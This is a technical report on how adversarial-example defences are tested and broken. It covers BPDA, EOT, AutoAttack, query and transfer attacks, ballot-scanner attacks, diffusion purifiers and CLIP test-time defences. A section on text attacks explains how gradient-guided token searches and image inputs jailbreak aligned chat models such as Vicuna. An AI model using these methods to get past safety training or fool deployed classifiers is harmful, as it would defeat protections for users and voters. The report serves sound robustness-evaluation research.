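When the attack uses cross-entropy loss, the first network seems to become more robust as the perturbation budget grows, which is impossible. At a budget of 255/255, the true robust accuracy is zero, and only the attack with the modified loss reduces the measured accuracy to zero.

The ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles showed another sign of masking. At the full budget, FGSM reduced its accuracy to 0%, while three multi-step attacks left it at 100%. The FGSM result is hard to reconcile with a first gradient of exactly zero, unless the FGSM run computed the gradient differently.

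Zero gradients did not always hide errors at small budgets. The ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles kept 100% accuracy at 8/255 even under the repaired attack. Its accuracy was also 100% under the cross-entropy attack, but that attack would have given the same result whether or not the network was robust.

Printing and scanning made the attack much less effective overall. At 16/255, the digital images of altered blank bubbles always fooled all six models trained with borderline marks. After the bubbles were printed on a laser printer and scanned on an office scanner, the linear model still misread all of them and one transformer misread 86.4%. The other transformer misread 15.6%, ResNet-20 misread 3.8%, and the remaining two models misread none. Even so, Mahmood and colleagues calculate that fooling the machine on 10% of bubbles could reverse a two-point margin if 12% of voters leave that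 race blank and some voters submit ballots that the machine has flagged for having two votes.

### The re-test of nine defences

Athalye and colleagues introduced BPDA when they re-tested defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. They attacked all nine that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, each under its own threat model. Alongside BPDA they used reparameterisation and EOT, which came from earlier work.

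| Defence | Dataset | Budget | Remaining accuracy | Main attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 0% | BPDA |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 5% | High-confidence examples |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (L2) | 0% | BPDA and EOT |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 0% | EOT |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (L∞) | 0% | EOT |
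| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 9% | BPDA |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (L2) | 55% | BPDA |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 47% | Standard gradient attack |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (L∞) | 15% | Standard gradient attack |

The L2 budgets are root-mean-square changes per pixel, so they are not comparable with those elsewhere in the report. ImageNet is a benchmark of full-sized photographs. For defences that can include adversarial training, the table gives the result without it.

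The first seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues consider six of them fully circumvented and the seventh, Defense-GAN, only partly. Local intrinsic dimensionality is a measure for detecting adversarial examples, which its inventors did not intend as a defence. It uses an input's distances to its nearest neighbours, and following its gradient fails because those neighbours change as the input moves. The attack instead made the classifier very confident in the wrong answer, without trying to fool the detector. At a budget of 0.015, the detector passed 97% of these images as harmless, compared with 98% of unmodified images.

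The last two defences did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and the re-test could not refute their claims. Cascade adversarial training trains a network on one-step adversarial examples and on examples made by attacking an earlier network with a many-step method. Its designers claimed only 16% accuracy under a strong attack they had run themselves. PGD training keeps more than 70% at the same perturbation budget, so a defence can avoid obfuscating gradients and still offer little protection.

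### More steps and more starting points

Some attacks fail because they stop too early, even though their gradient code and loss are sound. One defence trained an ensemble of networks to give diverse predictions. According to Tramèr and colleagues, its designers ran PGD for only 10 steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget, which is unlikely to be enough for the attack to converge. The designers reported 30.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.02. Croce and Hein's version of PGD, with the standard cross-entropy loss and 100 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.18%.

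A defence can also make the search harder, so that an attack needs more steps than usual. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes adversarial logit pairing, a defence that Kannan and colleagues proposed in 2018, which trains a network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reduced such a network's accuracy to 0.6% with a targeted white-box attack, under the defence's own threat model.

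Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested the wider family of logit pairing methods in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They found that two variants that need less computation, which pair the logits of unaltered images or penalise large logits, only made the attacker's optimisation harder. They thought adversarial logit pairing might add some robustness, though much less than its designers had claimed. They also found that PGD results depended heavily on the attack's settings.

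Those settings include the number of steps, their size and the number of random restarts. If one run has a 10% chance of finding an error on a given image, 20 independent restarts have an 88% chance. A tester can increase steps and restarts separately until accuracy stops falling. That rules out stopping too early, but accuracy can also stop falling because the gradient or loss is wrong.

### What AutoAttack automates

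Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that testers would not have to choose these settings by hand. It has four parts:

- **APGD with cross-entropy.** Auto-PGD, or APGD, starts with a step of twice the budget and adds some momentum from the previous step. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point found.
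- **APGD with a targeted DLR loss.** This aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- **FAB.** This gradient attack looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes.
- **Square Attack.** This uses random search and only the model's outputs.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. The combination matters because every attack except targeted DLR fell at least 59 points behind the best one on at least one network. Targeted DLR was never more than 12 points behind. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD left 89.48% accuracy with cross-entropy and 0% with DLR. On another, FAB left 58.13%, while APGD with cross-entropy left 2.06%.

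A fixed set of attacks can still miss masking that none of them was designed to handle. On a k-winners-take-all network, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 18.50%. Square Attack alone, run with ten restarts and twice the queries, reduced it to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. The averaged-gradient attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.16% on a different network with the same defence. That result is not directly comparable with the others, but together they suggest that the standard settings overestimated robustness.

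The standard version also computes gradients through whatever code the tester supplies. If that code contains a rounding step, three of the four parts get no useful gradient, and the result depends on Square Attack. AutoAttack does not supply the stand-in that BPDA uses. For randomised defences, Croce and Hein use a modified version that averages 20 gradients per step, which may be too few for a noisy defence. It leaves out FAB because FAB's results lie so close to the boundary that a new random draw can undo them. The targeted DLR loss needs at least four classes, so it can't run on a two-class problem such as the ballots. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence.

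### Designing an attack around one defence

Tramèr and colleagues go further and argue that no one can automate adaptive attacks. They attacked thirteen defences from recent conferences and lowered the accuracy of every one without using new techniques. The designers of nearly all these defences had already tried adaptive attacks, but they had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without fitting it to their own. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) treats these results as part of a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them.

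Tramèr and colleagues first read the defence's paper and source code to find reasons why the original test might have failed and to work out which components affect the answer. They then write a loss that is easy to optimise and consistent, meaning that a higher loss always corresponds to a stronger attack. They choose a way to optimise it, study the failures and revise the loss. They try plain gradient descent first and add complexity only when it fails, because the failures of a simple attack are easier to diagnose.

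Reading a defence's source code can reveal its fault, as it did for an ensemble defence based on error-correcting codes. Each network in the ensemble answers a different yes-or-no question about the image, and the system chooses the class whose pattern of answers fits best. The designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, far above the roughly 10% that the mid-grey argument allows for ten equally common classes. They took the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against masking.

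The code applied a sigmoid, which squeezes each answer into the range from 0 to 1, then a logarithm and a softmax. The attack's loss added another logarithm. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this chain was numerically unstable. They removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm from the attacked version and used the margin loss, which lowered accuracy from the reported 57% to under 20% at a budget of 0.031. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starting points and kept any adversarial example found along the way, even if PGD later moved past it. These changes lowered accuracy further, to below 5%.

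In the other case, an attack combining PGD with EOT had only limited success because it optimised the wrong objective. *The Odds are Odd*, a 2019 defence, adds random noise to an image many times and compares the resulting logits with the originals. If the gap between the logits of the predicted class and another class changes too much, the system rejects the image as adversarial. Its designers claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

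Tramèr and colleagues worked out why the test detects these attacks. An adversarial example close to the decision boundary changes class under noise, and the test detects the change. PGD moves well past the boundary, but it makes the network more confident than it is on ordinary images, which the test also detects. EOT keeps the wrong answer stable under noise but doesn't correct the excess confidence.

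They therefore stopped maximising the classification error. They chose an unmodified image x_t from another class and used PGD to make the attacked image's logits match it, by minimising

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

The resulting images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of them, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise. Applying EOT to this new objective reduced the detection rate to zero.

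## Attacking without a usable gradient

BPDA, EOT and the logit losses all send a gradient back through at least part of the system. An attacker who can't do that, because the weights are secret or the software can't compute a gradient, can still run the system and look at its outputs. The main drawback is the number of queries this takes, where a query is one run of the system on an input the attacker chooses.

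### Estimating a gradient from outputs

The most direct method measures finite differences one coordinate at a time, with a query at a distance η on either side of the input. That takes two queries per coordinate, or four for the small classifier. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 coordinates, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, one gradient takes 301,056 queries, and a 20-step PGD attack would take about six million. Backpropagation computes the same gradient with roughly the computation of a few runs of the network.

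Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) changes all the coordinates at once. The attacker draws a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 at random and computes

estimate = v · (L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)) / 2η

This takes two queries, however many coordinates the input has. At (1.0, 0.5), the true gradient of the small classifier's loss is (−0.36, 0.24). The direction v = (1, 1) gives an estimate of (−0.12, −0.12), which has the wrong sign for the second input, and v = (1, −1) gives (−0.60, 0.60), which is too large in magnitude for both. The average of the two estimates equals the true gradient.

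The errors arise because the slope along v is a sum over all coordinates, so the estimate for one coordinate also contains every other coordinate's slope with a random sign. If all 3,072 entries of a gradient have the same size, the noise in each estimate is about 55 times as large as the entry. Averaging over n directions divides the noise by √n, so reducing it to the size of the entry takes about 3,072 directions, or 6,144 queries, which is as many as the coordinate-wise method needs to estimate the whole gradient.

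SPSA is useful because an attack can make progress with an inaccurate gradient estimate. With 128 directions (256 queries), about 58% of the estimate's signs are correct. A step along those signs raises the loss about 16% as much as a step along the correct signs, but uses only 1/24 of the queries needed to find the correct ones.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, compared SPSA with two other estimators on an undefended ResNet-50. NES is much like SPSA but draws its directions from a normal distribution. ZOO works one coordinate at a time, and the version tested lacked some shortcuts that its designers used on large photographs. Each attack ran for at most 300 steps on 100 photographs, at an L∞ budget of 2/255. The network's accuracy without an attack was 75%.

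| Estimates per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

A full SPSA run with 256 estimates per step uses at most 76,800 in total, about half as many as one coordinate-wise gradient of a 224-pixel image requires. That was enough to successfully attack most of the photographs.

### SPSA against published defences

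Uesato and colleagues studied how much published accuracies depended on weak attacks. They define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the model's true worst-case loss and the loss the attack achieves. They tested four defences that they expected to be obscure and one, adversarial training, that they did not, using 1,000 images per defence except for PixelDefend, where they could test only 100. Their SPSA attack took up to 100 steps, with 8,192 estimates per step.

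| Defence | Dataset and L∞ budget | Accuracy under the weaker attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% (transfer) | 0% (SPSA) |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% (transfer) | 10% (SPSA) |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% (transfer) | 0% (PGD through the whole system) |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% (21 fixed patterns) | 1% (EOT) |
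| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% (PGD) | 51% (SPSA) |

Only the first two drops in accuracy came from a gradient-free attack. Both are still good evidence, especially the result for PixelDefend, which cleans images through a computation so long that its gradient vanishes. Athalye and colleagues had already reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9% with BPDA, which has little in common with the gradient-free attack but gave nearly the same figure. Uesato and colleagues add that every query repeats the slow cleaning step, so a tester with more computing power might find more errors.

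On the adversarially trained network, where the gradient is informative, SPSA did slightly worse than PGD despite using a very large number of queries. It succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of all the images tested.

### Random search that keeps what works

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, don't estimate a gradient at all. Their attack needs only the scores the system gives to each class. In its L∞ form it works like this:

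1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel of each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and choose a new shift of +ε or −ε for each of its colour channels.
3. Query the system. Keep the square if it reduces the correct class's lead over the best other class, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the system makes an error or the queries run out.

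The first squares cover 5% of the image, which makes them about 50 pixels wide on a 224-pixel photograph.

This is much stronger than sampling independent random points, because the attack accumulates its gains. For example, if a linear score has 3,072 inputs of equal weight, an attacker who starts from random signs, flips one input at a time and keeps every flip that helps will reach the best possible perturbation after about 3,072 queries. The best of 100,000 independent points would change the score by only about 1/22 as much.

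Squares help because convolutional networks apply small filters to neighbouring pixels, and a uniform patch can change a filter's output more than the same number of scattered pixels can. On an undefended ResNet-50, with an L∞ budget of 0.05, the attack needed 73 queries on average, while a version that changed scattered pixels with independent signs needed 401. Across three undefended photograph classifiers, successful attacks took an average of 31 to 197 queries, depending on the classifier, and at most 0.3% of attacks did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 queries. For one classifier the median was a single query, so the stripes alone were usually enough.

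Gradient masking can still defeat an attack that doesn't use backpropagation. Andriushchenko and colleagues took Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, trained to resist L∞ changes, and attacked it with an L2 budget of 2.5, where its gradients are a poor guide. PGD with 100 restarts left 36.0% accuracy, while one run of Square Attack left 2.4%. Among other score-based attacks with the same 10,000 queries, Bandits, which estimates gradients from finite differences, left 32.4%, SimBA 75.8% and SignHunter 94.9%. SignHunter did so badly because it tries only the corners of a small box inside the L2 budget. A tester using SignHunter as the black-box check would have concluded that PGD was working well.

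Random search can also replace many PGD restarts. On one of the logit-pairing networks that Mosbach and colleagues had studied, accuracy was 70.6% after a single run of PGD, 5.0% after 10,000 restarts, and 2.6% after a single run of Square Attack.

### Seeing only the label

Some systems return only a label, without scores. Finite differences are then useless because the label almost never changes over a small step, and random search has no information about which changes are helping.

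Label-only attacks therefore start with an input that the system already gets wrong and move it towards the original. Suppose the attacker of the small classifier starts at (0, 0.5), which has a score of −1, and wants an adversarial example near (1.0, 0.5). A binary search along the line between the two points finds the boundary at about (0.33, 0.5), and takes ten queries to locate it to within a thousandth of the line's length. This point is 0.67 from the original, which exceeds the budget of 0.5. The attacker then queries points around it. Those with a higher second input get the wrong label and those with a lower one get the right label, which shows which way the boundary runs. By moving along the boundary towards the original, the attacker can get as close as (0.6, 0.9), at a distance of 0.4.

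Each query yields just one yes-or-no answer, so these attacks usually need more queries than attacks that use scores. But a saturated softmax doesn't affect them, because saturation doesn't change the predicted labels.

### Borrowing a gradient from another network

A transfer attack computes the gradient on a substitute network, so the attacker may not need to query the target until testing the resulting input. The attack's success depends on how similar the two networks are.

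The high-level guided denoiser shows how much a transfer attack can overestimate robustness. The defense uses a trained network to remove perturbations before classification, and it won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks that did not take it into account. The original "white-box" test transferred adversarial images from the classifier without the denoiser, which left 75% accuracy. But the denoiser is differentiable, and running PGD through both networks reduced accuracy to 0%. The substitute in the original test had the classifier's exact weights, but it was still not similar enough to the full defense for the attack to transfer well.

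Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, measured the effect of the substitute more systematically. GHOST, a transfer attack that randomly varies the substitute's internal connections, fooled an adversarially trained transformer on 0.53% of photographs when the substitute had ordinary training and on 8.16% when the substitute was adversarially trained. Published robust networks can therefore help someone attack other robust networks. Against an undefended ResNet-50, however, the adversarially trained substitute lowered GHOST's success rate from 49.36% to 17.95%.

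### How far the attacks get on robust networks

The low query counts for Square Attack come from undefended networks and a fairly large perturbation budget of about 13/255. Djilani and colleagues ran 13 black-box attacks on 5,000 photographs at 4/255 and compared them with AutoAttack. The table gives success rates on two adversarially trained networks, with ordinary substitute networks used for the transfer attacks. SignFlip is a label-only attack.

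| Network | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip | Best transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 4.29% | 2.92% |
| Swin-L, a large transformer | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.65% | 1.14% |

On the ResNet-50, an attacker who saw only the network's scores broke just over a third as many images as one with full access, and an attacker who saw only its labels broke about a tenth as many. Djilani and colleagues conclude that robustness to AutoAttack is a reasonable proxy for robustness to black-box attacks. They found one exception, a combination of a robust network and an ordinary one. It ranked second under AutoAttack but did worse than lower-ranked networks against several transfer attacks, probably because the substitute networks used to craft those attacks resembled its ordinary component.

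More queries can narrow the gap. With 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, or a million queries per image, Square Attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier to 88.25% at an L∞ budget of 0.3. The best white-box result at the time was 88.13%. PGD had reached 89.3% with 2,000 gradient steps per image, so Square Attack lowered accuracy slightly more but ran the network hundreds of times as often.

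Recent work uses query budgets of the same order. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) also allows a million queries against this kind of classifier, in five runs of 10,000 to 400,000, and reports that longer runs often succeed. *GreedyPixel* (2025) claims results comparable to gradient-based methods, but also finds that the query limit matters a lot, especially for difficult images. Robust accuracy under a query attack therefore means little unless the number of queries is reported with it.

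The operator of an online service can limit queries, watch for long runs of similar inputs or alter the scores it returns. New defences against score-based attacks are still appearing, such as *Dashed Line Defense* (2026). Djilani and colleagues describe an earlier one that changes the logits to mislead these attacks while preserving accuracy. This is a form of gradient masking aimed at an attacker who sees scores instead of weights. The adversarial examples remain, and label-only and transfer attacks don't use the altered scores.

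| Attack | What the attacker needs | Queries | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise differences | Scores | 6,144 per gradient at 32 × 32 pixels; 301,056 at 224 × 224 | The score is flat over a distance η, or one gradient exceeds the query limit |
| SPSA | Scores | Two per random direction, with up to thousands of directions per step | The score is flat over a distance η, or there are too few directions to average out the noise |
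| Square Attack | Scores | One per trial; under 200 on average for undefended photograph classifiers, up to a million for a robust digit classifier | Saturated, altered or noisy scores hide which changes help |
| Label-only | Labels and a misclassified starting point | One per label, and usually more in total than with scores | The label varies at random near the boundary, or the queries run out |
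| Transfer | The weights of a similar network | None until the attacker tries the result | The substitute differs too much from the target |

### Phone models that no tool could differentiate

Some developers treat the lack of a gradient as a defence. Many phone apps include a neural network in TFLite, a format that supports running models but not computing gradients. An attacker can unpack the app, convert the model to a format that supports gradients, and run PGD. *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool to block this conversion. The tool gives the layers meaningless names, moves the weights out of the model file into a compiled library, and adds false shapes, connections and layers that the library ignores.

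Zhou and colleagues tested the tool on ten models, including a fruit recogniser and a skin cancer classifier from real apps. Three conversion programs had worked on nine or ten of the original models but failed on all the obfuscated ones, so FGSM, PGD and a similar many-step attack could not run. For these attacks, the researchers report only whether the software could generate an attack, and give no perturbation budget, success rate or robust accuracy.

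That supports the paper's narrower conclusion, that the tool stops people from making gradient attacks with existing software, but it isn't evidence of robustness. The obfuscated versions gave exactly the same outputs as the originals on 1,000 random inputs per model, as the designers intended, so an adversarial example for the original model should also fool the obfuscated one.

An attacker still has several ways to find an adversarial example. Zhou and colleagues concede that the tool cannot stop query attacks, which they consider less effective than white-box ones. But the attacker has the app, so no operator can limit or monitor the queries. The obfuscated MobileNet, a small photograph classifier, took 63 seconds to process 1,000 inputs on their workstation. At that speed, 10,000 queries take less than 11 minutes, and Square Attack needed far fewer for most photographs on undefended classifiers.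 The attacker could also use the model's answers to train a substitute. The weights are also still on the phone, inside the compiled library. Zhou and colleagues say recovering them would take considerable manual work, but someone has to do it only once per app.

The same gap can appear in tests that do run gradient attacks. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) defends a malware detector by rounding its input features more coarsely when the detector is uncertain. The paper assumes an attacker who knows everything but lists only gradient-based attacks. It attributes its strongest result, against Carlini and Wagner's attack, to "gradient disruption" from the rounding. It sensibly uses a stand-in to pass gradients through the rounding step, but a query attack would show more directly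 whether the rounding removes errors or only makes them harder to find with gradients.

### Text has no small steps

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the loss is differentiable with respect to those numbers. The attacker cannot follow the gradient, though, because a slightly altered embedding usually doesn't match any token.

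The usual workaround writes each token as a one-hot vector, with one entry per vocabulary item, all of them 0 except for a 1 at the chosen token. The gradient with respect to this vector gives a guess about every possible replacement at once. For replacing token a with token b, the predicted change in loss is

L(b) − L(a) ≈ (e_b − e_a) · ∇L(e_a)

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings. This is the same first-order approximation that FGSM uses, but FGSM applies it to a small change. Here e_b may be a long way from e_a, and the slope at e_a may say nothing useful about the loss there.

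Suppose an embedding is a single number e and the attacker wants to minimise a loss of (e − 1)². The current token is at 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2, and the possible replacements are at 1 and 4. Linear estimates from the gradient give loss changes of −2 and −8, so an attacker relying on them would choose the token at 4. The actual changes are −1 and +8. The gradient is computed correctly, but it ranks the worse token first. With an image, the attacker could have taken a short step and computed the slope again.

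When an attack on a language model fails, the model may be robust or the attack may be poor at searching. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) faced this ambiguity in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* when they tried two existing attacks on Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid harmful output. The attacks were ARCA, which replaces tokens one at a time, and GBDA, which optimises probabilities over tokens. With up to 30 tokens to change, ARCA succeeded in at most 8% of cases and GBDA in about 1%.

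To find out which explanation was right, the researchers built test problems that they knew had solutions. They took a fragment of text from Wikipedia, placed a huge number of token sequences before it, and ran GPT-2, an older, smaller language model, on each combination. When there were too many sequences to try them all, they sampled a million at random. After "Barack", for example, the model almost always continues with "Obama", but a few preceding texts make it produce a closing bracket instead. They chose harmless continuations with a probability of about one in a million and asked each attack to find any sequence that produced them. Brute force had already found such a sequence for each problem, so any failure was due to the attack.

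| Tokens the attack could use, relative to the known solution | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| The same number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Even with ten times as many tokens, the better attack missed more than two thirds of the solutions. These attacks were therefore too weak for their failure on Vicuna to be evidence that it was robust. The test used a different model and a different goal, so it does not show that Vicuna had errors to find. Carlini and colleagues argue that attacks that fail on GPT-2 are unlikely to do better on harder, aligned models, and they want any attack to pass such tests before testers rely on it.

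Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that accept images, because pixels, unlike tokens, can be changed in small steps. PGD on the pixels succeeded every time, including on a system that passes its image features to a frozen copy of Vicuna. The language model that had withstood the text attacks was easy to steer through a continuous input. This didn't show that any text could do the same, because an image can produce embeddings that no token has. The researchers conjectured that better text attacks would succeed.

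Zou, Wang and colleagues supported the conjecture a month later, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Their method uses the one-hot gradient only to shortlist candidates, then measures their actual loss, so a bad first-order guess wastes a query instead of misdirecting the search. It succeeded against Vicuna on most of the requests they tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* later broke most of the language-model defences it examined, using random search and human testers as well as gradients.

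## Testing defences added around frozen weights

Many recent defences leave a network f frozen and add something around it, such as a stage that cleans the image or a rule that corrects the network's internal representation. The deployed system then computes a different function, F. An attacker who can read and differentiate every weight of f is still attacking the wrong function if they follow the gradient of f alone. Testers of purifiers, the defences that clean the image, often haven't used the full gradient of F because it takes a lot of computation. Most designers of test-time defences for the image-text model CLIP have chosen not to use that gradient in their tests.

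### Cleaning the image first

A purifier passes each image through a generative or compression model before the frozen classifier sees it. The hope is that such a model reproduces ordinary image content but not the fine pattern an attacker has added. DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues proposed in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It first adds enough random noise to drown the attacker's pattern, then removes the noise in many small steps:

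x_T = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

x_{k−1} = D_k(x_k) + fresh noise, for k = T, …, 1

Here a sets how much of the original image survives, and D_k is one denoising step.

To compute the gradient through the purifier, backpropagation needs the intermediate values from all T steps. If one step stores a gigabyte of them, 100 steps store 100 gigabytes, which is more than most graphics cards hold. Because the purifier adds random noise, the attack also needs EOT, which averages the gradient over several draws of the noise. With 20 draws per gradient and 200 attack steps, attacking one image takes 20 × 200 × 100 = 400,000 denoising steps forwards and as many backwards.

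A tester can save memory by storing only the images between steps and recomputing everything else on the backward pass. This gives the exact gradient and takes roughly one more forward pass of computation. Other shortcuts change the gradient. A tester can treat the purifier as the identity function, differentiate a shortened chain of ten steps instead of 100, or use the adjoint method, which reconstructs the intermediate images by solving an equation backwards. Errors in that reconstruction make the gradient less accurate. An attack that uses one of these shortcuts may fail because its gradient is inaccurate.

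Nie and colleagues used adjoint gradients with AutoAttack and reported a robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in L∞. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) attacked the same defence with the same budget and type of classifier. They used PGD with EOT and backpropagated directly through the denoising steps, or through a shortened version of them. Robust accuracy fell to about 47%, so the original attack had overstated the defence's robustness by at least 24 points.

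*DiffBreak* (2025) also objects that earlier implementations computed the gradient incorrectly in several places and that most evaluations purified each adversarial image only once. An attacker can usually submit the same image repeatedly. If the system misclassifies it on 20% of noise draws, ten submissions produce at least one error 89% of the time. A majority vote over several purified copies reduces this risk, but the paper also presents an attack that defeats the vote. *DiffBreak* defines a successful attack differently from Lee and Kim, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

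Compression models used as purifiers raise a similar problem because they round their internal values, so the attacker needs a stand-in for the rounding as well as a gradient through the decoder. *Keep It Real* attacked such purifiers with up to 400 steps and found that those producing realistic images were hard to break. For one model, however, the attack worked about as well when random noise replaced the gradient, which makes it a random search in high dimensions, even at 400 steps. The paper attributes the resistance of realistic compressors to their realism rather than to gradient masking. That may be right, but an attack that does no better than noise can't show it. Any tester can run the same control by replacing the gradient with noise of the same size, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the success rate drops.

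### Four defences for a frozen CLIP

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on 400 million captioned images. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers. To classify a picture, the user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the sentence whose embedding is closest in direction to the image's. It can therefore handle classes that nobody trained it to recognise. Many other systems reuse its public weights.

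CLIP has almost no robustness of its own. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, measured an average accuracy of 62.57% over 13 datasets, which 10 steps of PGD at an L∞ budget of 4/255 reduced to 0.11%. The best adversarially fine-tuned version in their comparison had only 9.87% accuracy under attack, and its accuracy on clean images fell to 37.93%. These poor results are why designers look for defences that leave the weights unchanged.

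**Test-time counterattack (TTC).** Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, noticed that images attacked with PGD are oddly stable. A little random noise moves their embeddings less than it moves those of clean images. TTC uses this as an alarm. It adds noise n to the image and computes

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

where f is now the image encoder. If τ is at least 0.2, the system classifies the noisy image. If τ is lower, the system runs a small PGD attack of its own, which pushes the embedding as far as possible from where it started. The system doesn't know the right class, so it can only hope that moving away from the attacker's position leads somewhere better.

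**Prompt tuning (R-TPT).** Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) tune CLIP's text prompt separately for each image. R-TPT makes many altered copies of the image and tunes the prompt using the copies on which CLIP is confident. It then averages the predictions, giving less weight to copies whose embeddings lie far from the others.

**Feature correction (ATAC).** Su and Balogh flip the image and rotate it by 15 and 30 degrees each way, which gives five copies. Attacks are sensitive to such changes, so the copies should have embeddings closer to the right class. ATAC subtracts each copy's embedding from the original's and checks whether the five differences point in a similar direction. If their average cosine similarity to the mean difference exceeds 0.85, the system treats the image as attacked and shifts its embedding by seven times the mean difference. (As printed, the formula moves the embedding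 away from the copies, whereas the explanation needs it to move towards them. A tester would have to settle this from the code.)

**Feature correction with adjustable strength (ReACT-CLIP).** Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, argue that no fixed correction suits both weak and strong attacks. Their system adds weak and strong noise to the image, measures how far each moves the embedding, and computes

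r = (d_strong − d_weak) / d_weak

The embeddings of attacked images barely move under weak noise but move a lot under strong noise, so r grows with the strength of the attack. The system then averages the embeddings of ten noisy copies of the image, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 + 0.042r. If the embedding moves 0.2 under weak noise and 0.5 under strong noise, r is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.093. The system moves the original embedding towards the average by twice the distance between them. It applies this correction only if r plus a second score is at least 0.7. The second score measures how much a mild alteration of the image changes the predicted probabilities.

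Su and Balogh compared the first three on the same 13 datasets and timed them on a subset of the datasets:

| System | Clean images | PGD at 4/255 | Seconds per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 62.57% | 0.11% | 3.6 |
| TTC | 58.65% | 19.74% | 20.7 |
| R-TPT | 60.37% | 33.05% | 916.3 |
| ATAC | 60.20% | 80.94% | 18.4 |

The PGD attack behind these figures takes no account of the defences.

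### A shared habit of attacking the encoder alone

Malik and colleagues state unusually clearly that their attacker can read the frozen encoders and text prompts and compute gradients through them, but doesn't know that a defence exists. They call this the convention of the field and name TTC, R-TPT and four other CLIP defences that follow it. All the attacks they report, including 100-step PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and AutoAttack, assume this attacker. In these papers, "white-box" therefore means full knowledge of only part of the system. The original test of the guided denoiser had the same gap, and Uesato and colleagues later broke that defence.

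Malik and colleagues' main result is that ReACT-CLIP's accuracy hardly changes as the attack gets stronger:

| L∞ budget | CLIP alone, 10 steps | ReACT-CLIP, 10 steps | ReACT-CLIP, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.52% | 65.38% | 64.59% |
| 1/255 | 3.40% | 58.47% | 58.99% |
| 4/255 | 0.07% | 61.04% | 63.67% |
| 8/255 | 0.03% | 59.92% | 63.37% |
| 16/255 | 0.02% | 59.83% | 64.25% |

The 10-step columns average 12 datasets, but the last column averages only nine of them, so it is not directly comparable with the others. Under the 10-step attack at 32/255, ReACT-CLIP scored about 59%, while every competing defence scored below 5%.

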